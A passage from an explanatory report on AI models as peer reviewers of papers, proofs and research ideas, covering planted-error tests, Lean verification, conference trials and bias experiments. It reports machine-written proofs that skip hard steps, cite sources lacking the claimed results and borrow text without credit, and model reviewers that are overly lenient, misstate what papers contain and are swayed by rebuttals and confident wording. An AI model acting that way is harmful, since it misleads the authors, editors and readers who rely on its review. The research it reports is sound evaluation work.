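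One paper and one annotator are too little evidence for correcting the published rates. The check also left out false alarms, where the grading is less reliable. The judges' verdicts on detections correlated with one another at 0.90 or more, but their verdicts on whether a general complaint was false correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58.

### Reading a paper in layers

A reader can catch some errors only by remembering one part of a paper while reading another. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, built a test for such errors from 257 AI conference papers. A model mapped each paper's argument, linking the main claims to the evidence and technical details behind them. The researchers then used the map to insert 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim, so that a false main result would count differently from a wrong minor setting.

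The reviewer goes through the main text in three passes. It first outlines the paper, then uses the outline to take detailed notes on evidence, assumptions and gaps, and finally writes the review from those notes. With four reviews per paper, at least one caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the best of three earlier systems.

Part of this gain came from the model rather than the method. The earlier systems ran on OpenAI's models, while the layered reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4. When Teo and colleagues gave one earlier system the same Claude model and stopped it from cutting off long papers, it improved considerably, but layered reading still added a large gain. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the models in the table above, so a newer model might benefit less from layered reading.

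The grader in this study, OpenAI's o3, probably undercounted the layered reviewer's correct detections, since it recognised only 86.8% of them in a check. The panel in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues erred in the opposite direction. This is one reason not to compare detection rates from different tests.

When a reviewer misses a contradiction, the miss alone doesn't show what went wrong. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) describes how to diagnose missed errors in figures by giving the model different kinds of help in separate runs, such as the name of the relevant figure, an instruction to look for contradictions, or a close-up of the flawed part together with the conflicting text. If the reviewer finds the error when told which figure to check, the owner should make it inspect every figure. If it still misses the error with the figure and the text side by side, the owner needs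 a better model.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because they can disturb the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of the contradictions they had planted, and the readers judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. Testers also tend to choose errors that contradict something else in the paper, because those are easy to grade. A natural error, such as a wrong assumption, may be consistent across every section.

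Testers can also choose how hard planted errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, discarded a first set of errors in psychology papers because the models found them too easily. The final set of 100 included deletions as well as false statements, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. That score depends on which errors Litvak chose as well as on the model's ability.

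Every system missed the same seven of the 100 errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A reviewer has to know what should be there to notice a deletion, so a checklist of what papers in the field must report might help. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were false.

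Results on natural errors are weaker. Teo and colleagues tested their layered reviewer on papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of an error. It raised a problem similar to the stated error in 26% of the papers and the exact error in 16%. The best figures for the earlier systems were 18% and 9%. Natural errors may be harder to find, but most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match against a review.

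Any detection rate for natural errors is uncertain because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found 13 contradictions in biomedical papers, of which the models found only one. But GPT-5 found five that the evaluator had missed. Scoring against the evaluator's list alone would have counted those five as false alarms.

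An owner can test a reviewer by planting errors in papers from the field it will work in. The errors should be the kinds that would change a decision, and some should be deletions. Twenty errors are too few, because a reviewer that catches 14 of them could have a true detection rate from about 48% to 85%. With about 80 errors, the range narrows to roughly ten points either way. A person should grade a sample of the reviewer's detections and a sample of its complaints about papers with no planted errors.

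### How experts grade a proof

Mathematics has the strictest standard, since one false step can invalidate a whole proof. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts graded 39 machine-written solutions to ten problems in June 2026. The solutions came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that call public models.

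Each solution was labeled with an animal name instead of its author's name, and two or three specialists refereed it as they would for a journal. They could rate it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

Minor and major revisions were the hardest to tell apart. The organisers told referees to call a revision minor only if they were so confident another specialist could fix the error that they wouldn't need to see the correction. Otherwise it was major. This test is useful for model reviewers too, because they have to decide whether the correction needs checking instead of relying on a vague sense of how serious the error is.

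Four systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, so someone using only one of them should expect fewer passes. For two of the other problems, the best solution needed major revisions, and on the last, in geometry, no system made substantial progress. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

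The referees often found that solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and skipped the hardest steps. Some offered only "standard arguments" for a key claim, and some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reviewer who judges a proof by its general level of detail will therefore be too generous. It is better to start with the steps described as standard, ask for each in full, and open the cited papers.

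The grades mainly measured correctness. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording and even labels from an earlier paper by the person who posed the problem, without citing that paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

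### What a computer-checked proof settles

Grading large numbers of results takes a lot of expert time. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in over 700 manuscripts. First Proof's referees met for two days to judge 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages. At that rate, grading 700 manuscripts would take about 540 experts two days, even if every manuscript were that short.

About 42% of the release came with a computer-checked Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Three out of 700 is not an estimate of the error rate, because specialists could not have read most of the manuscripts carefully in that time. The withdrawals do show that a mistake as small as a wrong sign can invalidate a result. Zubeldia and colleagues planted a flipped sign on a minor term and classed it as a subtle error.

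A Lean proof rules out such a mistake in the reasoning. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so "standard arguments" can't replace a hard step. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem is true given its axioms. A reviewer still has to confirm that the file has no placeholders for missing steps and no added axioms, but a computer can list both.

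The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. Suppose the problem is to show that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If the formal version leaves out the word "positive", Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a counterexample, which is correct but doesn't resolve the original problem. A theorem can also be trivially true because its conditions contradict each other and nothing satisfies them.

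Such gaps between what mathematicians write and what they mean are common. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports a search for counterexamples to statements in mathematics preprints. In 28% of the 656 papers from before August 2026, the worst problem was a statement whose intent was clear but which was literally false in some edge case. Another 30% had a minor error that was simple to repair, and 6% had a major error in a central claim. Anyone who translates such a paper into Lean has to decide what its statements should have been.

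The reviewer therefore needs to check the statement and its definitions rather than the proof, which is usually much longer. Someone who knows the field should read all of them, including any definitions the author wrote for the project. It also helps to test each definition on familiar examples and to have someone who hasn't seen the original wording translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. New concepts need the most care. One First Proof problem concerned a structure that its contributor had only recently defined, so no existing library would contain an agreed formal version.

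The reviewer also still has to check novelty and credit. Formally proving each solution in the October 2025 Erdős announcement would not have made any of them new, and Lean would not have detected the uncited borrowing in First Proof.

A manuscript without a Lean proof still benefits from a model's review. Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which sometimes catches serious mistakes. The search found no counterexample in 61% of the 137 papers from August and September 2026, up from 36% of the earlier papers. The share with major errors fell from 6% to 1.5%, though the later figure represents only two papers. Checking drafts with AI before posting may explain the improvement, but the two groups could also differ in subject or author.

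### Code that runs and claims that nothing can check

In computational fields, rerunning the code is the closest equivalent to a formal proof, though it settles less. It can show whether the program produces the reported numbers, which catches copying mistakes and invented results. But a program can run without errors and still train on its own test data or do something other than what the paper describes. For the two-language idea, a rerun might confirm that the method flagged 30% of false answers, but not that the questions were typical or the answer key was right. The reviewer also needs to read the code alongside the claims and, where possible, run it on new data.

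In much of science, running code can check even less. No program can decide whether a questionnaire measures anxiety or whether an economist has ruled out the other explanations for a price change. A reviewer can still check the arithmetic and look for contradictions, which has some value. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024. Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, after adjustment for the authors' reputations.

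All of that information came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition. Its judgments of originality and significance added nothing, and the same pattern appeared with accounting papers and with GPT-5. Publication doesn't prove that a paper is correct, and editors may favour papers that look careful. The result still supports using a model for the technical check and leaving people to decide whether the work matters.

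When no program can test a criticism, the reviewer should at least make it easy for a person to check. One of Skepthical's agents looks for numerical problems that its scripts can't check, and it must attach an exact quotation from the paper to each one. The system discards any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the paper. This removes complaints about statements the paper doesn't contain, and the quotations help readers find the relevant passages, but the remaining complaints can still be wrong.

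## Reviewing complete papers

Authors use the comments in a review of a complete paper to improve the work, and an editor uses the verdict to decide whether to accept it. A model can be good at writing comments but bad at reaching verdicts, or the reverse. For example, it could make five useful comments on every paper and still fail to separate the papers worth accepting from the rest.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

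The AI Scientist writes papers faster than its developers can read them, so they built an automated reviewer to score the papers. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o revised each review over five rounds, and the system combined five reviews per paper. Lu and colleagues reported that its verdicts matched ICLR 2022's decisions on 70% of 500 papers. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on 73% of them, excluding withdrawn papers.

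Lu and colleagues tested the 2026 version on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a second set from 2025, which is after the model's training data ended. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a reviewer that rejects everything gets 50%.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it also rejects | Balanced accuracy |
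|---|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee, 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 48% | 66% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs on par with humans. Its balanced accuracy is comparable, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. One human committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted, while the model accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected.

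Leniency is the more damaging fault when a system can produce any number of weak papers. If 10 of 100 machine-written papers deserved acceptance, a reviewer with the 2025 error rates would accept about 8 of them and about 47 of the other 90. Lu and colleagues measured these rates on papers written by people, so the rates for machine-written papers could be higher or lower.

The developers nevertheless use the reviewer to track their own progress. Its scores for the AI Scientist's papers rise with newer models and with more computing, and the average is now close to borderline for a conference workshop. Without human scores for the same papers, it is hard to tell whether newer models do better research or write papers that the reviewer scores higher for other reasons.

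Human reviewers have judged only three of the papers. The developers picked them by hand, checking the topic, code and formatting, and submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One machine-written paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the developers had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

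### A conference with machine authors and reviewers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers had first used ICLR papers to refine the models' shared instructions, to bring the models' scores closer to human scores.

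The three models still applied very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. The average pairwise correlation between their scores was 0.48. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), a separate analysis of the public reviews, found that the highest and lowest model scores were at least three points apart on 49% of papers. Every model review also listed a confidence of 5 out of 5, so stated confidence could not help readers decide which score to believe.

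The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the model reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. These gaps reflect both how harshly each model scores and how well it judges.

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

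The organisers accepted 48 of the 79 papers that the models had passed and rejected the other 31. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the models rejected, so the trial can't show how many of those were good.

One of the most useful checks at the conference was a program that searched the web for every reference and flagged those without a match. It required no judgment of quality, and it flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers. Anyone reviewing machine-written papers can run such a check first and have a person look at the flagged references.

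### Scientists grade the comments

Authors usually care more about a review's comments than its scores. The best evidence on comments comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 45 scientists grade individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviews. The model reviewers read the same early manuscripts and could open supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

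For each paper, a scientist in the field also chose the best and worst human reviewer. The last column of the table gives the share of comments that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
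| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 20. This is impressive because the scientists picked the top human separately for each paper. GPT-5.2 made more false comments than that human, but its correct comments were more often important.

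Differences in review length complicate the comparison. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five comments per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A human who makes five important points and then lists five small corrections gets 50%, even though the corrections are useful. Across all the ratings, the top-rated humans made 544 comments that were good on all three measures, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259, although GPT-5.2's average comment was better.

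The scientists' judgments of significance were also noisy. Two scientists rating the same comment agreed on its significance 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31). This noise mostly averages out over hundreds of comments, but a shared preference for detailed writing would not. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, and each of the other two models' reviews on about 30%.

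### How much the comments overlap

When every comment from one reviewer was paired with every comment from another, two model reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of pairs, against 3% for two humans. These percentages depend on how many comments each reviewer makes. Two models with four comments each produce 16 pairs, and 21% of those is about three matches. Two humans with nine comments each produce 81 pairs, and 3% of those is two or three matches. If each comment matches no more than one other, two models share most of their comments, while two humans share about a quarter of theirs. The difference is still large, but it is closer to threefold than to the sevenfold difference between the percentages.

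Models overlapped with humans much less than with each other. One model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, and another human raised 26%. No human made about a quarter of the models' comments, and 82% of those comments were correct. Adding one model to a group of human reviewers therefore adds new and mostly valid points, while a second model adds fewer new ones.

### Recurring weaknesses

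Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 remarks about the models' weaknesses into 16 types. The most common, with 54 remarks, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it.

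Another 46 remarks were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about information that a model reported as missing but was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript described the correction and included an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to a model summarising what it has read when it runs out of room, which loses details it needs later. The scientists also complained that the three models' reviews repeated one another and that some long reviews did not specify what to change.

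An owner can reduce some of these errors by having a fresh run of the model search all the files for each item listed as missing in a review before the comment reaches the authors. Adding a short list of the field's conventions to the instructions may help with the most common complaint, although Kim and colleagues did not test that.

The models were strongest at laborious checks. The scientists most often praised the models' attention to statistics and methods, followed by their reading of submitted code. One expert admitted rarely opening the code because reading it takes so long.

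Kim and colleagues also built an automatic version of their study, PeerReview Bench, to test newer models without recruiting scientists. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 comments instead of five, it raised 42% of the best human comments, up from 27%. Quality did not fall according to the automatic grader, which is a reason to allow more than five.

The grader's scores should be read with caution, however, because a model grader can agree with experts about one reviewer and greatly overrate another. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's comments as good on all three measures, while the scientists rated 60% that way on nearly the same papers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% from the grader and 50% from the scientists.

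### One model review for every AAAI paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports how participants at the AAAI conference responded to the model reviews. The system examined each of the 22,977 papers in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole process cost less than $1 per paper. In a test with planted errors, it caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Each review was labelled as AI-generated and contained no score or recommendation.

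The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members, who rated human and model reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Model reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria.

| Criterion | Model reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
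| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding undue emphasis on minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review | 0.22 worse |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In written comments, respondents complained most often about poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. These complaints match the weaknesses that Kim and colleagues found in biology, medicine and physics, so the problems probably aren't specific to one discipline or system.

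The survey may overstate the preference for model reviews. Authors gave only 575 responses about the model reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors favoured the model reviews more than reviewers and committee members did, possibly because only the human reviewers could recommend rejection.

Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% said the model had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their assessment of the paper.

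### The claim that AI reviews are now better

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for model reviews so far. The study used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays selected experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

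GPT-5.5 then judged which review of each paper was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The model reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and contained incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human reviews.

Critics responded within days. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models reason in similar ways, so one may favour another's review. Li also argues that the editors could not judge scientific depth because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a model wrote the criteria for the comparison, that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may not have known the fields, but credits the paper with a wide range of checks.

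Some of those checks partly answer the first objection. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, to test whether the judge merely preferred that style, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. But rewriting a review doesn't change which points it raises. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often raise the same points, so GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's reviews because they made the same criticisms GPT-5.5 would have made.

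The editors' verdicts don't have that problem, and their agreement with GPT-5.5 is real evidence, though it is weaker evidence that the criticisms were right. A review can be clear, detailed and well organised and still demand something that specialists consider unnecessary. Checking claims against the manuscript would often miss such a demand too, because the manuscript doesn't explain what is normal in the field.

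This may be why the two studies disagree about accuracy. Specialists who had studied the papers found more false comments in the models' reviews than in the best human's. They also rated GPT-5.2 at least as good as that human on only about half of the papers, whereas Erz puts Claude Opus 4.8's share of wins in the Harvard study at nearly 100%. Opus 4.8 is newer and could be much better. To find out, specialists would have to read the Harvard papers closely and grade both sets of comments without knowing their source.

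Other comparisons that King and Worthington cite had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know the source of each review preferred the models' reviews on five of seven criteria.

Li's other objection is to the burden on authors after the review. Journals usually require authors to answer every point, and Li has seen an AI review with more than 30. If 14% of those points were false, as with GPT-5.2, the authors would have to rebut about four and work through many minor ones. No study has tested model reviews under that requirement, and King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Until someone does, editors can avoid much of the burden by making replies to model comments optional.

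### Useful comments and reliable decisions

None of these three studies tested accept-or-reject decisions. Kim and colleagues graded individual comments, the AAAI system gave no recommendations, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Evidence on decisions comes from studies that compare a model's verdicts with a conference's, and the results look contradictory.

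Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, report one of the highest figures for agreement with conference decisions. Their system had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b review papers in different roles, such as theorist and experimentalist, and a further run weighed all the reviews and made a decision. These decisions matched the conference's on ICLR 2025 papers 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference used their opinions to make its decisions.

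*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found almost no useful agreement on papers from the same conference, with a kappa of 0.112 for the best method. If ReviewerToo accepted about as many papers as the conference did, its 81.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. Part of this difference comes from the mix of papers in each test.

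### How the acceptance rate changes accuracy

The AI Scientist's reviewer accepted 83% of the 2025 papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. The table shows how a reviewer with these same rates would perform at different conference acceptance rates.

| Share accepted by the conference | Reviewer's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Reviewer's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
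| 44%, as in Lu and colleagues' 2025 sample | 63% | 56% | 0.29 |
| 32%, as at ICLR 2025 | 59% | 68% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 52% | 90% | 0.10 |

Every row uses the same reviewer. It is more accurate than a policy of rejecting every paper in the first row but much less accurate in the last, because it errs mainly by accepting weak papers and the last row has many more of them. A stricter reviewer would instead become more accurate as the acceptance rate fell. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the test's acceptance rate and the accuracy of rejecting every paper.

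### How easy papers raise the score

The difficulty of the papers also matters. Sahu and colleagues chose their sample to cover every type of decision, which left out most of the ordinary accepted papers.

| Decision | All ICLR 2025 submissions | ReviewerToo's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for a talk or spotlight | 593 | 593 |
| Accepted as a poster | 3,115 | 300 |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 7,894 | 1,000 |
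| Rejected without review | 70 | 70 |

Talks and spotlights, the accepted papers judged best, make up 16% of all accepted papers but 66% of the accepted papers in the sample. They should be easier to tell from rejected papers than posters are, since many posters were barely accepted.

Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of talks and spotlights, 60% of posters and 80% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they show how much a result can fall when the borderline papers are put back. The reviewer's accuracy would be 81% and its kappa 0.63 on ReviewerToo's sample, but 75% and 0.45 on all the submissions.

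Huang and Zhou measured this effect directly. They first tested GPT-4o-mini on 232 papers, spread about evenly across most levels of human score, and then on all 11,513 submissions with scores. They counted a paper as acceptable if its average human score was at least 6. The acceptance rate was about 40% in both sets, but the kappa for their Elo tournament fell from 0.267 to 0.076. Far more papers in the full set had scores close to the pass mark, where a small error changes the verdict.

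The kappa of 0.112 came from asking GPT-4o-mini for a simple rating of each paper. At first this method had a kappa of 0.004, because the model gave nearly every paper at least a 6. Huang and Zhou then raised the pass mark until the model rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. The resulting kappa of 0.112 corresponds to an accuracy of about 57%, which is lower than the 59.5% from rejecting every paper. A single human reviewer, compared with the average of the others, had a kappa of 0.341.

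This is a low estimate of what current models can do, because GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and read only titles and abstracts in this test. The systems' designs also explain some of the gap between the two studies. Huang and Zhou tried gpt-oss-120b, the model behind ReviewerToo, on their 232 abstracts, and its best kappa was 0.161, even though the wide spread of scores made that set easier. ReviewerToo gave the model full papers and combined many reviews. Nobody has run both systems on the same papers, so we can't tell how much of the gap each factor explains.

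### Using a model's verdict

An owner who wants a model to make decisions should test it on a random sample of the papers it will screen, including borderline ones. The owner should report the acceptance rate, the accuracy that rejecting every paper would achieve, kappa, and separate error rates for good and bad papers. The owner should then set the pass mark using the model's scores on those papers. If the owner can use 30 of 100 papers, accepting the 30 with the highest scores is a better starting point than accepting every paper that scores 6 or more.

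Reviewers should also give their verdict before reading any reply from the authors. When Sahu and colleagues let their reviewers read a rebuttal written by another model, the reviewers accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. One reviewer role's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, fell from 70.7 to 60.4. A reply can still correct a factual mistake in a review, but a person should check the correction against the paper before changing the verdict.

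## Testing a model reviewer for bias and manipulation

The rebuttals in ReviewerToo swayed the reviewers without changing the research. The order of two ideas, the confidence of the wording or the name of a university can also sway a reviewer. One experiment, with small variations, can measure all of these effects.

### Change one thing and repeat

The owner makes two versions of each item that differ in a single feature that should not affect the verdict, then compares the scores:

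1. Edit 50 or more items so that only the chosen feature changes, and have someone check that both versions make the same claims on the same evidence.
2. Have the reviewer score each version in a fresh run, with the same prompt.
3. Have it score some unedited items about ten times each, to measure how much its scores vary by chance.
4. Compare the average difference between versions with that chance variation.
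5. Count the decisions that change, and subtract those that change when the reviewer simply scores the same version again.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran such a test on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and a cautious one, with instructions to keep the content the same. Six other models then reviewed both versions.

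One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the confident versions an average of 4.6 out of 10 and the cautious versions 4.2. When it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.49, so the difference between two single reviews has a standard deviation of about 0.69 (0.49 × √2). A gap of 0.4 on one paper could therefore easily be noise. Averaged over 504 papers, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.69/√504, or 0.03, and the gap is about 13 times that. Even 50 papers would have been enough to detect the gap, with a 95% interval of about ±0.2. These figures ignore the possibility that the rewriting affects some papers' scores more than others, which would widen the intervals somewhat.

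With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Confident wording raised its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. Qwen3 VL also preferred the confident versions, but almost none of its decisions changed because it gave nearly every paper about 8. A bias changes the most decisions when many scores are close to the pass mark.

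A test that finds no bias needs a further check, because the edit made to the papers may have been too weak to reveal one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between papers rewritten to resemble native and non-native English. They then told the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style and repeated the test. This time, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the non-native version higher, so the edit was strong enough to reveal a bias based on linguistic style.

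Rewording alone can also affect a reviewer's judgment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, planted subtle defects in research proposals and matched each defect with a sham edit that reworded the text without harming it. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all 120 comparisons between an original and a sham edit as ties. Its preference for the originals over the defective versions therefore came from the defects, not the rewording.

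Testing a model reviewer for bias takes an experiment, because its written reviews may not reveal the bias. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models preferred answers labelled as an expert's but never mentioned the label in their reasons. A reviewer can also agree well with people and still be biased. Of the six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with human scores but also had the strongest preference for confident wording.

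### Order of presentation

To test for order effects, the owner shows the reviewer the same two ideas in both orders. If the winner changes, the cause may be the order or just noise. Suppose a judge has no order bias and picks the idea it prefers with probability *p* each time. Two runs will then disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a judge picks one item in a pair with probability *p* on every run, regardless of order, noise alone changes the winner between two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 24% when *p* is 0.86, and it can never exceed 50%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges that could not declare a tie changed the winner on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. Noise alone could explain the lowest figure but not quite the highest. Also running each pair twice in the same order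 would separate noise from position bias.

Newer models are fairly consistent when the order of two research ideas is swapped. *Ideation Arena* tested 11 judges on 500 pairs in both orders, and ten of them kept their verdict on 71% to 93% of pairs. GPT-4o kept its verdict on only 45%. Its agreement with experts was almost the same in both orders, at 62.6% and 60.9%, so an accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem.

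The favoured position also differs between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for one pair. A judge in *OSCAR* (2026) instead picked the first answer more than 99% of the time. A prompt that warns against favouring the first item could therefore make some judges worse.

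Position probably affects the verdict most when a model detects little difference between the items, though the cause isn't settled. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. Verdicts that stayed the same after the order was swapped were right 60% to 69% of the time. When the swap changed the verdict, the one from the first order was right 47% to 51% of the time, so there was no reason to trust either order more.

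The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same idea wins twice. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,200 pairs of proposals and found that 250 had no stable winner. They left those pairs out of their ranking of four models and reported them separately. Counting them as ties gave the same ranking. Even the least favourable way of assigning winners to those pairs kept the same two models at the top, although the order of the top two and of the bottom two could change.

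Judging each pair twice would raise a five-round tournament of the 200 ideas from 500 judgments to 1,000. At the rate Wang and colleagues found, about 100 pairs would have no stable winner, and the owner could give each idea in those pairs half a win or ask an expert. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as about a third were in *Will the Judge Flip?*.

An owner should test for order bias first, because it can look like another bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that about 88% of a Gemma judge's choices simply went to whichever option came first, although they had seemed to show a strong bias for or against certain model families.

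### Length and polish

A longer proposal can look more thorough than a short one even when it contains no better idea. In *Ideation Arena*, the models chose the longer of two proposals from similarly rated systems 58.9% of the time for overall quality, 62.0% for significance and 50.9% for feasibility. The experts' rates ranged from 53% to 59%, so the models favored longer proposals only slightly more than people did. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer proposal can describe its experiment more precisely. An owner can test whether a reviewer rewards length itself by padding some ideas with sentences that add no information and checking whether their scores rise.

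Writing style can matter more. The table shows how often each model in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored one version of a paper above the other.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Standard deviation of repeat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.24 |
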